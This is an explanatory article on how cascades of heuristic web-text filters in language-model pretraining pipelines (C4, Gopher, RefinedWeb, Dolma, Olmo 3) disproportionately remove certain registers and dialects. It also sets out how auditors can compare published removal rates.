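# How stacked web-text filters exclude registers, dialects and communities from language-model training data

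## What a filter cascade is and how it can exclude a group

Developers of large language models take most of their training text from the public web and discard most of what they crawl before training. They usually do this with a pass-all cascade, a sequence of filters that keeps a document only if it passes every one. Many of the filters are very simple, such as a minimum length or a test for lines that end in a full stop. Many remove only a small share of pages, but these losses compound. Suppose each of ten rules passes 95% of one group's remaining pages and 90% of another's. After all ten, 60% of the first group's pages remain and 35% of the second's. The groups differ by five percentage points on each rule, yet a page from the second group is only 0.58 times as likely to reach the training set as a page from the first.

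That calculation treats failures on different rules as independent. If the same pages tend to fail several rules, more pages survive in both groups, and the gap between the groups can be narrower or wider, depending on which group's failures overlap more. A group here may be people, such as the speakers of a dialect, or a kind of writing, such as forum threads or manuals.

### From web page to training text

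Most pipelines start from the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web about once a month and gives the results away. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. The crawl leaves pages out before any filter is applied. The crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should not visit, and it prioritizes pages that are closely linked to the core of the web. A small forum that few other sites link to may therefore never be collected, and an audit of the later filters would not reveal that it is missing.

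The next stage is text extraction, which strips the code, menus and advertisements from a page and keeps the main text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, found that it still contained navigation menus and ads, so they extracted the text again from the raw pages. Their corpus, RefinedWeb, is a useful example because they describe every stage. The text of one page at one address counts as one document. After extraction, a small classifier identifies each document's language. After this stage, 48% of the original documents remained, and language accounted for most of the loss. Heuristic rules, hand-written tests that apply fixed thresholds to surface features of text, reduced this to 23%. Deduplication, the removal of exact and near copies, roughly halved the corpus again.

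Many pipelines add a quality classifier, a trained model that scores how closely a document resembles some chosen sample of good text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the counts for such a pipeline. It began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. The rules and an English filter left 38.7 billion, about 15%, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. A classifier then sorted the survivors into twenty quality tiers within each of 24 topics, and the builders used the tiers to choose what to train on and what to repeat. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, a little over 1% of the starting number. (That figure exaggerates the loss of distinct writing, since repeated crawls had collected many pages again and again.)

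Builders usually give the size of a corpus in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, which are often pieces of words. The web portion of Dolma, an open corpus that Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) documented in *Dolma*, has 1.93 trillion words and 2.48 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 tokens per word. The effect of a filter can look very different when measured in documents rather than tokens. A rule that drops many short pages removes a large share of the documents but a small share of the tokens.

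### Register and dialect

A register is a variety of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as news reports, recipes, song lyrics or discussion threads. Each has its own typical line length, punctuation and vocabulary. Researchers in language technology more often say "genre" for much the same thing. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used register labels to sort a large English web collection. They found about 695 billion tokens of informational description (wikis, information sites), 314 billion of interactive discussion, 32 billion of speech such as interviews, and only 20 billion of lyrics and poems. For their experiments, they used the less cleaned of two versions of the collection because cleaning "might disproportionately affect certain registers". They considered this risk plausible enough to guard against, but did not measure whether cleaning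 had this effect.

Dialect depends on the writer's region, class or ethnicity, while register depends on the occasion. African American Language (AAL) is the most common example in work on web filters. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a rule-governed variety that many, but not all, African Americans use. The paper mostly avoids the word "dialect" because AAL itself differs between regions and situations. Its grammar includes the habitual *be*, as in "He be driving".

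When a filter removes a page, it is easy to confuse the effect of dialect with the effect of register. A page of hip hop lyrics in African American Language (AAL) has short lines without full stops because it is a lyric, and a punctuation rule would remove a country song for the same reason. Comparing all AAL pages with all other pages therefore combines the effects of dialect and register in one number.

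### Why builders chain simple rules

Penedo and colleagues report that a significant fraction of raw web pages are machine-generated spam, mostly lists of keywords, boilerplate, or strings of special characters, so web text needs filtering. Keyword lists lack ordinary function words, spam repeats itself, and broken pages have too many symbols. A dataset builder can write a rule for each of these features and keep only the pages that pass every rule. To catch a new kind of junk, the builder can add another rule without changing the old ones.

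Rules also take little compute. Soldaini and colleagues ran a copy of an earlier corpus's rules at 122 processor-hours per terabyte. The entire filtering stage of *Olmo 3*, including scoring by classifiers, cost about $11,300 and processed more than 20 million documents per dollar. Because a page must pass every test, the order of tests on whole documents doesn't change which pages are kept, so builders can run the fast tests first. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) explains that it orders its steps this way to avoid running compute-heavy ones on pages that other steps would remove anyway. Order affects which pages are kept only when a step edits the text, since later rules then test the edited version.

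A rule is much easier to inspect and dispute than a classifier's score. If a rule removes a page because too few of its lines end in punctuation, anyone can look at the page and disagree with the decision.

The same design has a drawback that can't be seen by examining one rule at a time. A page that easily passes nine rules but narrowly fails the tenth is removed, whereas in a weighted score its strength on the nine could make up for the failure. Adding a rule can never bring a page back. Developers also reuse rules from earlier projects. Soldaini and colleagues combined all the rules from DeepMind's Gopher model with one from C4, the corpus that Google built in 2019. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model for phones, describes filters that descend from both.

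### The case for calling rules neutral

Dataset builders had ethical as well as practical reasons for using simple filtering rules. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the Gopher paper, explains that the team used only simple heuristics because a classifier trained on a "gold" set such as Wikipedia could favour one demographic or "erase certain dialects or sociolects from representation" (a sociolect is a social group's variety of a language). Penedo and colleagues made this a design principle called "neutral filtering". They used no machine learning beyond language identification and filtered adult content only by web address. Soldaini and colleagues cited arguments from both teams when they chose rules for Dolma.

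A classifier trained on Wikipedia can pick up any of Wikipedia's habits, wanted or not, and nobody can easily list which ones it has picked up. A hand-written rule has a known criterion, but it can still suit one way of writing better than another. When Penedo and colleagues ran their filters over The Pile, a collection that mixes web text with books, code and papers, they had to adjust the rules on line length and character ratios to avoid "expunging books and code". They also warn that rules made for English may remove too much in other languages. The German team replaced the list of common words that a page must contain with a German one. Such a list may also fit some kinds of English better than others, but this would have to be measured.

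Penedo and colleagues cite *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) in support of avoiding machine-learned filters, but the paper also found that a simple list of banned words had removed 42% of documents in African American English from C4, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. Penedo and colleagues abandoned word lists of that sort for page text, so their own practice took account of the finding, but it still counts against the idea that a rule is neutral because a person wrote it.

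Narrow use of the term "quality filter" has helped to obscure rule-based filtering. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) warns that quality filtering carries "an implied judgment of preferred values", though people often assume it is neutral. But the survey reserves the term for classifiers, so it lists RefinedWeb and Dolma as using no quality filter, even though both corpora were filtered with long lists of rules. Soldaini and colleagues were more candid about their own filters, describing the criteria in a footnote as "inherently ideological".

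This evidence does not show that rules always remove the most text from informal or marginal writers. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) expected filters to keep more of organisations' polished pages than of individuals' pages, but the Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. They also note that they tested each filter separately, while real pipelines stack them.

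### Three ways a group can lose text

The plainest loss is the removal of whole documents. It shows up in document counts, and it is what the opening example describes.

Line-level excision, which deletes single lines from a document and keeps the rest, is harder to notice than the removal of a whole document. A forum thread might contain forty short replies, most without a final full stop, and one long notice from a moderator. A rule that deletes lines without closing punctuation may leave little except the notice. The page still counts as kept, and a label assigned before filtering still marks it as discussion, even though most of the replies are missing. In Dolma, the punctuation rule alone marked 22.73% of characters for removal, more than all the Gopher rules combined (15.23%).

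Removing lines can still discard less text than rejecting whole documents. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that cuts out text rather than rejecting whole documents wherever possible, and it kept 16.4% more tokens than the document-level filter in the comparison. But a line rule can also lead to the loss of whole documents. RefinedWeb drops a document if line corrections remove more than 5% of it, and the *Olmo 3* pipeline drops documents that its line removals have "obliterated". *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text, kept the punctuation rule for cleaning pages but stopped using it to reject them after finding that it threw out many valid texts.

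A group can also lose share when the filters keep a larger fraction of other groups' pages. If the second group in the opening example wrote 10% of the pages in the pool, it wrote about 6% of the pages that remain. When a developer trains on a fixed number of tokens, share is the most important measure, because a smaller share means fewer tokens from the group. A cascade that removed 85% of every group's pages would not change any group's share. Shares can also change without any removal, as when builders repeat the documents that a quality classifier ranks highest.

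### What exclusion does and does not mean

Exclusion here means that a group's pages survive filtering at a lower rate than other pages. It can happen without intent, without a rule that mentions the group, and without removing every page; in the example, a third of the group's pages get through. A low survival rate alone does not prove harm. Much of what the rules remove is spam, and a good filter will remove more of a group's pages if the group's label also covers a lot of spam, such as product listings in a regional variety of English. Someone has to read a sample of the removed text to tell whether the filters removed spam or useful writing.

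People who read text that filters have removed often judge it worth keeping. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged sentences from Common Crawl and would have kept 88.5% of the content that pretraining filters had flagged. This figure needs caution because it comes from two students and a set of 500 sentences that deliberately over-represented cases where automated systems disagreed. The filters were also looking for hateful, toxic or sexual content, so the figure gives no error rate for rules on length or punctuation.

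Lucy and colleagues point out that removal is not always a bad outcome, since a writer may object to being included on grounds of copyright or consent. So not every lost page is a harm, but this is a weak defence of the filters, because a punctuation rule removes pages whether or not their authors want to be included. Site owners who want to refuse can use robots.txt, and Common Crawl also publishes a registry of the legal opt-out requests it has received.

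Text missing from a web corpus may still enter a model's training data through another source. Penedo and colleagues deliberately blocked Wikipedia and arXiv because they expected developers to add those sources separately. Dolma includes 89 billion tokens from Reddit alongside its web pages, which replaces some of the discussion that web filters remove. The filter cascade has a greater effect on text that has no such second source.

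Finally, the text that passes the filters may still represent a group poorly. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers of AAL to judge texts in C4 and concluded that more than a quarter of its AAL texts may be inappropriate for a model to generate. Some texts that resembled AAL came from corporate social media accounts.

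## Listing the rules, their thresholds and their order

Most cascades for English web text take their rules from the published C4, Gopher and RefinedWeb sets. An auditor needs the exact thresholds, which can be hard to establish. The C4 paper gives different numbers in different versions, and programmers have implemented the same written rule in ways that give different results.

### C4

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built C4 from the plain text that Common Crawl extracted from its April 2019 archive (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). Some of their rules delete single lines, and others discard the whole page.

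| A line or page must... | Unit | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| End in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | Line | Delete the line |
| Have at least 3 words (2020 text) or 5 words (2023 text) | Line | Delete the line |
| Not contain the word "Javascript" | Line | Delete the line |
| Not contain a policy phrase such as "privacy policy" or "uses cookies" (2023 text only) | Line | Delete the line |
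| Have at least 5 sentences (2020 text) or 3 sentences (2023 text) | Page | Discard the page |
| Contain no word from a public list of obscene words | Page | Discard the page |
| Not contain the phrase "lorem ipsum" | Page | Discard the page |
| Not contain a curly bracket | Page | Discard the page |
| Score at least 0.99 for English in the langdetect program | Page | Discard the page |
| Not repeat a three-sentence span found elsewhere in the corpus | Span | Keep one copy |

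The JavaScript rule was meant to remove the warnings on many pages to switch JavaScript on. The "lorem ipsum" rule was meant to catch the dummy text that designers put in unfinished pages, and the curly-bracket rule was meant to catch program code, since curly brackets are common in code and rare in prose. But a sentence in a programming tutorial may also mention JavaScript, so some builders have since narrowed the JavaScript rule to lines that also contain a word such as "enable" or "browser".

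Raffel and colleagues changed the two minimums as they revised *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. The first version lists neither. The 2020 version requires at least five sentences per page and three words per line. A revision from September 2023 swaps the numbers, to three sentences and five words. It also adds the rule on policy phrases and a step that strips Wikipedia's citation markers. The swap affects short, informal writing. "I don't know." has three words, so the 2020 rule keeps it as a line and the 2023 rule deletes it. A page with four sentences fails the 2020 minimum but passes the 2023 one.

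The later pair of thresholds may just correct a mistake in the description, but an auditor can't assume that any given copy of the code uses it. A version of the cleaning script adapted for Dutch still sets the thresholds at three words and five sentences. The dataset's history doesn't help either, because TensorFlow's catalogue lists five versions of C4, from 2.2.0 to 3.1.0, and has no release notes for any of them.

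That Dutch script also has details that the paper doesn't list. It deletes any line with a word of more than 1,000 characters, and it treats a line that ends in three dots as having no end mark. It counts the straight quotation mark as an end mark but not the curly one, so it removes a line of dialogue that ends with a full stop and a curly quotation mark. The rule as written in the paper would keep that line.

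The order of the tests inside the script also affects which pages are discarded. The script checks for curly brackets only in lines that have passed the punctuation and length tests. By then it has already removed any line of program code that ends in a bracket, so that line can't cause the page to be discarded, but a bracket in the middle of an ordinary sentence can. The written rule would discard the page in either case.

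The script counts sentences last, and only in the lines that remain. If a page has twelve sentences and eight are on lines without a final punctuation mark, only four are left to count, so a five-sentence minimum removes the page. This is an induced failure, meaning that the page fails a later rule only because an earlier step deleted part of its text.

### Gopher

The Gopher rules in *Scaling Language Models* test whole documents without editing them. DeepMind applied them only to its own web crawl, not to its books, news, code, Wikipedia or C4 subsets. The rules in the second half of the table limit repetition. In these rules, an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words.

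| Measurement | A document passes if |
|---|---|
| Length | 50 to 100,000 words |
| Mean word length | 3 to 10 characters |
| Hash symbols per word | At most 0.1 |
| Ellipses per word | At most 0.1 |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | At most 90% |
| Lines that end with an ellipsis | At most 30% |
| Words that contain a letter | At least 80% |
| Stop words (*the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with*) | At least two |
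| Duplicate lines, as a share of lines | At most 0.30 |
| Duplicate paragraphs, as a share of paragraphs | At most 0.30 |
| Characters in duplicate lines | At most 0.20 |
| Characters in duplicate paragraphs | At most 0.20 |
| Characters in the most frequent 2-gram | At most 0.20 |
| Characters in the most frequent 3-gram | At most 0.18 |
| Characters in the most frequent 4-gram | At most 0.16 |
| Characters in all duplicate 5-grams | At most 0.15 |
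| Characters in all duplicate 6-grams | At most 0.14 |
| Characters in all duplicate 7-grams | At most 0.13 |
| Characters in all duplicate 8-grams | At most 0.12 |
| Characters in all duplicate 9-grams | At most 0.11 |
| Characters in all duplicate 10-grams | At most 0.10 |

For runs of two to four words, the rule measures how much of the document the most frequent run fills. If "click here", which is ten characters long, appears 25 times in a document of 1,000 characters, it fills 25% and the document fails. For runs of five to ten words, the rule adds up the characters in every run that occurs more than once, counting overlapping characters only once.

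The table has 21 rows, or 23 tests if the upper and lower limits on document length and word length count separately. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai corpus modelled on Dolma, counts 11 rules in the same set. It also averages the n-gram measures within each family, because similar ones rise and fall together. The way of counting matters when multiplying pass rates, because six nearly identical tests would be treated as six independent ones.

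A document must contain "at least two" of the eight stop words, which could mean two different words or two occurrences of the same one. A list of headlines that contains "the" five times and none of the other seven words passes only if repeats count.

### RefinedWeb

Penedo and colleagues adopted Gopher's quality and repetition rules and added steps before and after them. The first added step checks only a page's address, blocking 4.6 million domains and scoring the words in the address against a list weighted by severity. They found that commonly used blocklists mistakenly included popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites. They also warn that word-based rules like C4's can easily block medical and legal pages.

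The language step drops a page if its highest score for any language is below 0.65, which usually means that the page has no natural text. This threshold can't be compared directly with C4's 0.99 because Penedo and colleagues used a different classifier, fastText, whose scores are on a different scale.

The last addition, line correction, runs after the document rules. It removes social media counters such as "3 likes", navigation buttons, calls to action, and lines that consist only of digits or a single word. If the corrections remove more than 5% of a document, the filter discards the whole document. C4 has no such limit, so a C4 page can lose most of its lines and stay in the corpus if enough sentences remain.

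### What later pipelines inherited

For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues added only one C4 rule to Gopher's set, the punctuation rule, which they applied to paragraphs. They also included C4 as a separate source and ran it through nearly all of their web pipeline. Pages from that source have therefore passed C4's blocklist, bracket rule and language threshold, and then all of Gopher's rules.

Dolma's Reddit section has its own cascade of filters. Soldaini and colleagues removed comments shorter than 500 characters, submissions shorter than 400, comments with fewer than three votes, and anything longer than 40,000 characters. Most short replies would fail the minimum-length rule, so an audit of how Dolma treats dialogue has to list these rules too.

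FineWeb, the web corpus that Hugging Face released in 2024, uses all of C4's filters except the punctuation rule, which its documentation calls "very destructive". On the dataset's discussion board, bpwl0121, in *why do you apply "All filters except the (very destructive) terminal_punct"*, asked whether the team had its own punctuation filter. The team said it did, and that its version removes less text and scores slightly better. A corpus described as using "the C4 filters" can therefore have been filtered with or without C4's most aggressive rule.

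DCLM, a 2024 project for comparing training sets, re-created RefinedWeb's rules and added a quality classifier after them. Like RefinedWeb, the *Olmo 3* pipeline of December 2025 drops documents that have lost too many lines.

Builders who adapt the rules to other languages keep some thresholds and change others. *FineWeb2* (2025), on Hugging Face's multilingual pipeline, keeps Gopher's minimum of two stop words but makes a new stop-word list for each language. Lists of a fixed length would not work well, since English has one very common "the" where German has *der*, *die* and *das*. The pipeline therefore takes every word above a set frequency in a reference collection. The builders had to correct for strings that weren't words and for English text in other languages' Wikipedias. Each list reflects its reference collection, so a dialect with few pages there has little influence on it. *Mangosteen*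 goes further and adjusts the threshold of each Gopher rule separately for Thai.

The old rules were still circulating in 2026, and not only in the German model for phones. NVIDIA's documentation for version 26.04 of NeMo Curator, its toolkit for preparing training data, includes a sample pipeline with the same kinds of tests but different thresholds. Its length rule is stricter than Gopher's, with a minimum of 80 words instead of 50. Its punctuation filter is far milder than C4's, because it deletes no lines and rejects a document only if more than 85% of the sentences lack an end mark.

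*Text Quality-Based Pruning for Efficient Training of Language Models* (2024) applies Gopher's stop-word test, with the same eight words, to each line. The result feeds into a quality score rather than a pass-all cascade, so better results on other tests can offset a failure.

### One rule, several implementations

Two pipelines that state the same rule and threshold may still implement them differently. When Lucy and colleagues reused Dolma's code for the Gopher rules, they found that it tested the median word length, and they changed it to the mean to match the original description.

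The median and mean tests can disagree in either direction. A technical page with 60 four-letter words and 40 file paths of 25 characters has a median word length of 4 and a mean of 12.4, so it passes the median test and fails the mean test. A song with 60 two-letter words ("oh", "no", "la") and 40 six-letter words has a median of 2 and a mean of 3.6, so it fails the median test and passes the mean test.

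The definition of a word has an even wider effect, because most of Gopher's quality rules depend on it. Dolma's code splits text at white space, which leaves punctuation attached to the words. A linguistic tokeniser, such as the one in the NLTK programming library, separates punctuation and splits contractions. The line "Well, I'm off!" therefore counts as three words in Dolma's code and six in NLTK.

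| "Well, I'm off!" | Split at white space | Linguistic tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 3 | 6 |
| Mean word length | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Words that contain a letter | 100% | 67% |

A page written entirely in this style would pass both the word-length and the letter rules under the first method and fail both under the second. The second method does make the 50-word minimum easier to meet, because it counts 50 "words" in half as much text. The choice of tokeniser affects pages with long sentences and little punctuation much less, so it can change the balance of registers in the filtered data even when every published threshold stays the same.

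Repetition rules differ in what they count as a duplicate. Dolma's code counts every copy of a repeated line, including the first, while DataTrove, Hugging Face's processing library, counts only the copies after the first. If one line appears four times in a twelve-line song, Dolma's method gives 4/12, or 0.33, and the song fails the 0.30 limit. DataTrove's method gives 3/12, or 0.25, and the song passes. Blank lines also match one another, so a program that doesn't discard them may find many duplicates in a poem with short stanzas.

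Dolma's code also overstates the share of characters in duplicate lines, because it counts spaces in those lines but not in the document's total. If a sixth of a document's characters are spaces, a true share of 17% comes out as 20.4%, just over the 0.20 limit.

Some differences arise during text extraction, before any rule runs. DeepMind wrote its own extractor for Gopher, designed to preserve line breaks and bullet points. If another extractor drops the bullet marks, the 90% bullet rule will never remove anything. If it breaks paragraphs at different places, it changes how many lines end in punctuation. An auditor who tests the same rules on text from a different extractor may therefore see them remove different documents than they did in the original cascade.

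### Order

The Gopher pipeline runs its quality rules before its repetition rules, and RefinedWeb runs the repetition rules first. Neither set of rules edits text, so the order affects only the first-failure counts, which assign each removed document to the first rule it failed. A 40-word page that repeats one line many times counts as too short in Gopher's order and as too repetitive in RefinedWeb's. As a result, published first-failure counts can make the same rule appear to remove many documents in one pipeline and very few in another.

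*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* puts line-level filtering near the start and checks for repetition later. The order can change which pages survive. A line filter may delete so much that a page becomes too short, but it may also keep a page in by deleting repeated menu entries before the repetition test runs. Some builders edit lines first so that the document rules measure the text that will go into the corpus.

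RefinedWeb applies its document rules before its line corrections, so the document rules measure text that will later shrink. The 5% limit keeps the effect of the line corrections small. If the limit is measured in words, a page of exactly 50 words can lose two and remain in the dataset.

Dolma deletes repeated paragraphs at the start and end of its pipeline. The first stage, a tool called CCNet, deletes paragraphs that recur across many pages, mostly headers and navigation. Dolma then removes duplicate URLs and documents before applying the quality rules and the content filters for toxic text and personal information. Soldaini and colleagues left the removal of the remaining duplicate paragraphs until last because it could disrupt the analysis of a page's content. The quality rules therefore run on pages that have lost their most common boilerplate but still contain some repeated paragraphs.

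### A checklist for each rule

An auditor can record a cascade in a table with one row per rule and a column for each of the six fields below.

| Field | What to record | Why the detail matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The test in plain words, with upper and lower limits as separate entries | "Gopher rules" can mean 11 tests or 23 |
| Unit acted on | Address, page, paragraph, line or sentence, and how the code finds its boundaries | Dolma applies C4's line rule to paragraphs |
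| Threshold | The number, whether a page exactly on it passes, and what any percentage is a share of | 5% of a document could mean words, characters or lines |
| Action | Delete the unit, discard the page, replace the text or lower a score | A failed stop-word test removes a page in Gopher and lowers a line's score in *Text Quality-Based Pruning for Efficient Training of Language Models* |
| Position | The rule's place in the sequence, and every earlier step that edits text | C4's script counts sentences after it has deleted lines |
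| Code version | The exact saved version of the filter code, the extractor and the tokeniser | The C4 paper's minimums differ between 2020 and 2023 |

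## Reading published removal rates on a common base

A removal rate means little without its unit and its base. The unit may be documents, tokens, characters or compressed bytes. The base may be everything the crawler collected, only the English pages, or only the text that reached one filtering step. Published reports mix units and bases, sometimes within a single figure, so "the filters removed 24%" and "the filters removed 51%" can describe the same filtering run.

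If 80% of the original pool reaches a rule and 60% is left after it, the rule removed 20% of the original pool, or 25% of what reached it (20/80). Losses given as shares of the original pool can be added to get the total loss, but if they are shares of the previous stage, the reader has to multiply the fractions kept at each stage to find how much of the pool remains. When a report doesn't make its base clear, a reader can try both calculations and see which one reproduces the final total.

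### RefinedWeb

Penedo and colleagues published two of the three columns below: the share left after each step and the share of its input that each step removed. The middle column is calculated by subtraction.

| Step | Left, % of original pool | Removed, % of original pool | Removed, % of what reached the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address filter | 97.76 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Text extraction | 96.31 | 1.45 | 1.49 |
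| Language identification | 47.51 | 48.80 | 50.66 |
| Repetition rules | 35.97 | 11.54 | 24.28 |
| Quality rules | 30.15 | 5.82 | 16.19 |
| Line corrections | 23.34 | 6.81 | 22.59 |
| Near-duplicate removal | 14.50 | 8.84 | 37.88 |
| Exact-duplicate removal | 11.67 | 2.83 | 18.47 |

The filters kept about 48% of the text that reached them, or 49% with the unrounded figures. This comes from dividing the 23% left after filtering by the 48% left after preparation. The line corrections removed nearly a quarter of the text that reached them, though this was less than 7% of the original pool.

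The caption of the same figure uses the wrong base for the loss to insufficient quality. It gives the loss as 24% "of remaining" documents, but 24% is the drop from 47.51% to 23.34% of the original pool. As a share of the remaining documents, the loss was 51%. A reader who takes the caption literally will conclude that the filters kept three quarters of the English text, when they kept half. The error is easy to miss because the figure also shows that the repetition rules alone removed 24.28% of the remaining text. The caption's 12% for duplicates is also a share of the original pool, and deduplication halved the text that reached it.

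Applying the percentages in the last column step by step reproduces the first column except at the final step, where the drop from 14.50 to 11.67 is a loss of 19.5%, not 18.47%. Readers can find this small discrepancy only by doing the arithmetic.

The units are a bigger problem. In the preprint, Penedo and colleagues add to the caption that they measured rates in documents during preparation and in tokens afterwards, but in the main text they call the 23% a share of documents. It is a document rate of 47.51% multiplied by a token rate of 49%, so it is neither the share of crawled documents that survived nor the share of crawled tokens. If the later filters mostly removed short pages, they kept less than 49% of the documents.

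*Olmo 3* reports deduplication rates that are similarly easy to misread. The first pass removed 24% of the "surviving" documents and the second an additional 43% of them. Deduplication reduced the stated count from 38.7 billion documents to 12.7 billion, or 33%, so both percentages must be shares of the original 38.7 billion. If the second were a share of the documents left after the first pass, 43% of the original documents would remain. The second pass therefore removed about 57% of the documents that reached it.

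### C4 in documents and in tokens

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports the size of C4 at three stages and in three units, which shows how much the choice of unit matters. The base for these rates is English pages, because the starting pool is the April 2019 crawl after language identification. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Documents | Tokens | Compressed size |
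|---|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other rules | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 TB |
| All rules except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 380 GB |
| All rules | 365 million | 156 billion | 305 GB |
| Kept by all rules | 33% | 11% | 13% |
| Removed by the blocklist, of what passed the other rules | 8% | 21% | 20% |
| Removed by the blocklist, of all English pages | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.3% |

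C4 kept a third of its English documents but only a ninth of their tokens, so average document length fell from about 1,270 tokens to 430. The line rules could have caused this by cutting text out of pages that stayed in, and the page rules may have contributed by removing longer pages than average. To separate the two effects, an auditor would need the length of each surviving page before and after cleaning, not just the totals.

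The blocklist is simpler to analyse because it removes only whole pages. Its token removal rate equals its document removal rate multiplied by the average length of the removed pages relative to that of all the pages it was applied to. The blocklist removed 30 million documents containing 42 billion tokens, or 1,400 tokens each, while the pages that had passed the other rules averaged 501 tokens. The removed pages were therefore 2.8 times as long as the average, so a loss of 7.6% of documents became a loss of 21% of tokens. Any banned-word rule can be expected to remove a larger share of tokens than of documents, because a long page has more chances to contain a banned word. A group that writes long pages will lose a larger share of them to the rule even if it uses the listed words no more often than anyone else.

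That difference almost disappears in the table's last row, where the blocklist removes 2.7% of documents and 3.0% of tokens, measured as shares of all English pages. The arithmetic is correct, but the other rules had already removed a much larger share of the tokens than of the documents, so the blocklist's share of the original tokens had to be small.

The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English, but that is also a percentage of only the pages that had passed every other rule. It excludes any pages in that variety that the punctuation and sentence rules had already discarded, so it measures an additional loss rather than the total.

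Token counts depend on the tokeniser. The C4 counts use the tokeniser of spaCy, a language-processing library, while Hugging Face counted about 36 trillion tokens after FineWeb's base filtering with the tokeniser of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. A before-and-after rate is reliable if both counts use the same tokeniser, but dividing one corpus's count by another's can mislead when the tokenisers differ. The choice of tokeniser may not explain every discrepancy between published counts. Penedo and colleagues list C4 at about 360 billion tokens, more than twice the 156 billion in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, and a change of tokeniser would rarely make so large a difference for English.

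Rates based on compressed size understate the share of tokens lost when a filter removes repetitive text such as menus, because such text compresses well. Character rates, such as the one Dolma reports for its punctuation rule, are closer to token rates. Converting them into document rates requires more data, because a line rule that removes 20% of characters may have taken a fifth of every page or all of some pages.

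### Olmo 3 and first-failure counts

*Olmo 3* includes one of the most detailed public accounts of losses by step. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

| Step | Documents removed (billions) | % of original pool | % of what reached the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address filters | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Length rules | 103.4 | 40.4 | 40.8 |
| Symbol rules | 56.5 | 22.1 | 37.7 |
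| Repetition rules | 32.1 | 12.5 | 34.4 |
| Line removals | 7.1 | 2.8 | 11.6 |
| English filter | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.4 |
| Sentence rules | 9.3 | 3.7 | 19.4 |

According to the accompanying text, the heuristic steps removed 76% of the pool, with the length rules alone accounting for 40%. The 76% is the sum of only the first four rows. Adding the line removals and the sentence rules, which are also heuristic, brings the total to 82%. The stated starting count of 252.6 billion documents is also slightly off. The removed and surviving documents sum to 255.6 billion, which fits the published percentages.

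These are first-failure counts, so they depend on the order of the rules. Suppose 400 of 1,000 pages fail a length rule and 300 fail a symbol rule, including 200 that fail both. If the length rule runs first, it removes 400 pages and the symbol rule removes 100. If the symbol rule runs first, it removes 300 and the length rule removes 200.

In the first order, the symbol rule removes 10% of the pool, but it would remove 30% if it ran alone, which is its marginal removal rate. Measuring against the pages that reached the rule closes only part of this gap. The rule removed 100 of those 600 pages, or 17%, because the length rule had already taken most of the pages that would have failed it. If only 60 pages failed both rules, the symbol rule would remove 240 of the 600, or 40%, which is more than its marginal rate. The last column of the Olmo 3 table therefore can't be read as a list of marginal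 rates unless failures on a later rule are equally common among the pages that earlier rules removed and the pages they kept.

A rule's first-failure share of the original pool cannot exceed its marginal rate unless an earlier step edits the text. The Olmo 3 pipeline removes lines before it applies the sentence rules, which discard any page with fewer than five sentences. Some of the 9.3 billion documents those rules discard may therefore have passed them before the line removals.

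The share of text a filter removes can depend heavily on when it runs, as the English filter shows. In RefinedWeb, language identification ran before the heuristic rules and removed 49% of the original pool. In Olmo 3, a filter with the same 0.65 threshold ran near the end and removed 2.4%. Both projects drew on Common Crawl, so Olmo 3's earlier rules had probably already discarded most of the pages in other languages. For example, a length rule that uses spaces to separate words would count very few on a page of Chinese. If so, much of the 40% attributed to the length rules is text that the English filter would have removed anyway, and the figure is a poor measure of how much English writing those rules remove.

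A first-failure table can easily mislead an auditor who wants to know which rule removes the most text from a group. If forum threads tend to be both short and full of symbols, the table will attribute nearly all of their loss to the length rule, but a builder who relaxes that rule will see most of those threads fail on symbols instead. The C4 counts serve a different and more practical purpose, because they compare the finished corpus with a version that omits only the blocklist. The difference, 30 million documents, is what the builder would get back by dropping the blocklist and changing nothing else.

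### English pages as a common base

Crawls contain different amounts of English, so rates for English corpora are easiest to compare when the base is the pages that a language filter has identified as English. As a control for their main study in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,904 unfiltered pages through their own reproductions of published pipelines. The pages came from 1,865 hosts in six Common Crawl archives of 2026. FineWeb's pipeline kept 8.7% of all the pages and C4's kept 15.3%. Of the pages that passed language identification, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2% and C4's kept 46.8%.

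Dividing the first pair of rates by the second shows that the two pipelines had different bases. About 26% of the sample passed as English in FineWeb's pipeline and 33% in C4's, probably because each has its own text extractor and language test. C4's pipeline therefore kept more pages partly because it admitted more of them as English and partly because its later filters were more lenient. The sample contains only about 500 to 600 English pages, so each survival rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and a builder would learn little by splitting the sample by register or dialect.

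| Corpus or test | Unit | Kept, % of English text |
|---|---|---|
| C4, 2019 crawl | Documents | 33 |
| C4, 2019 crawl | Tokens | 11 |
| RefinedWeb, before deduplication | Tokens | 49 |
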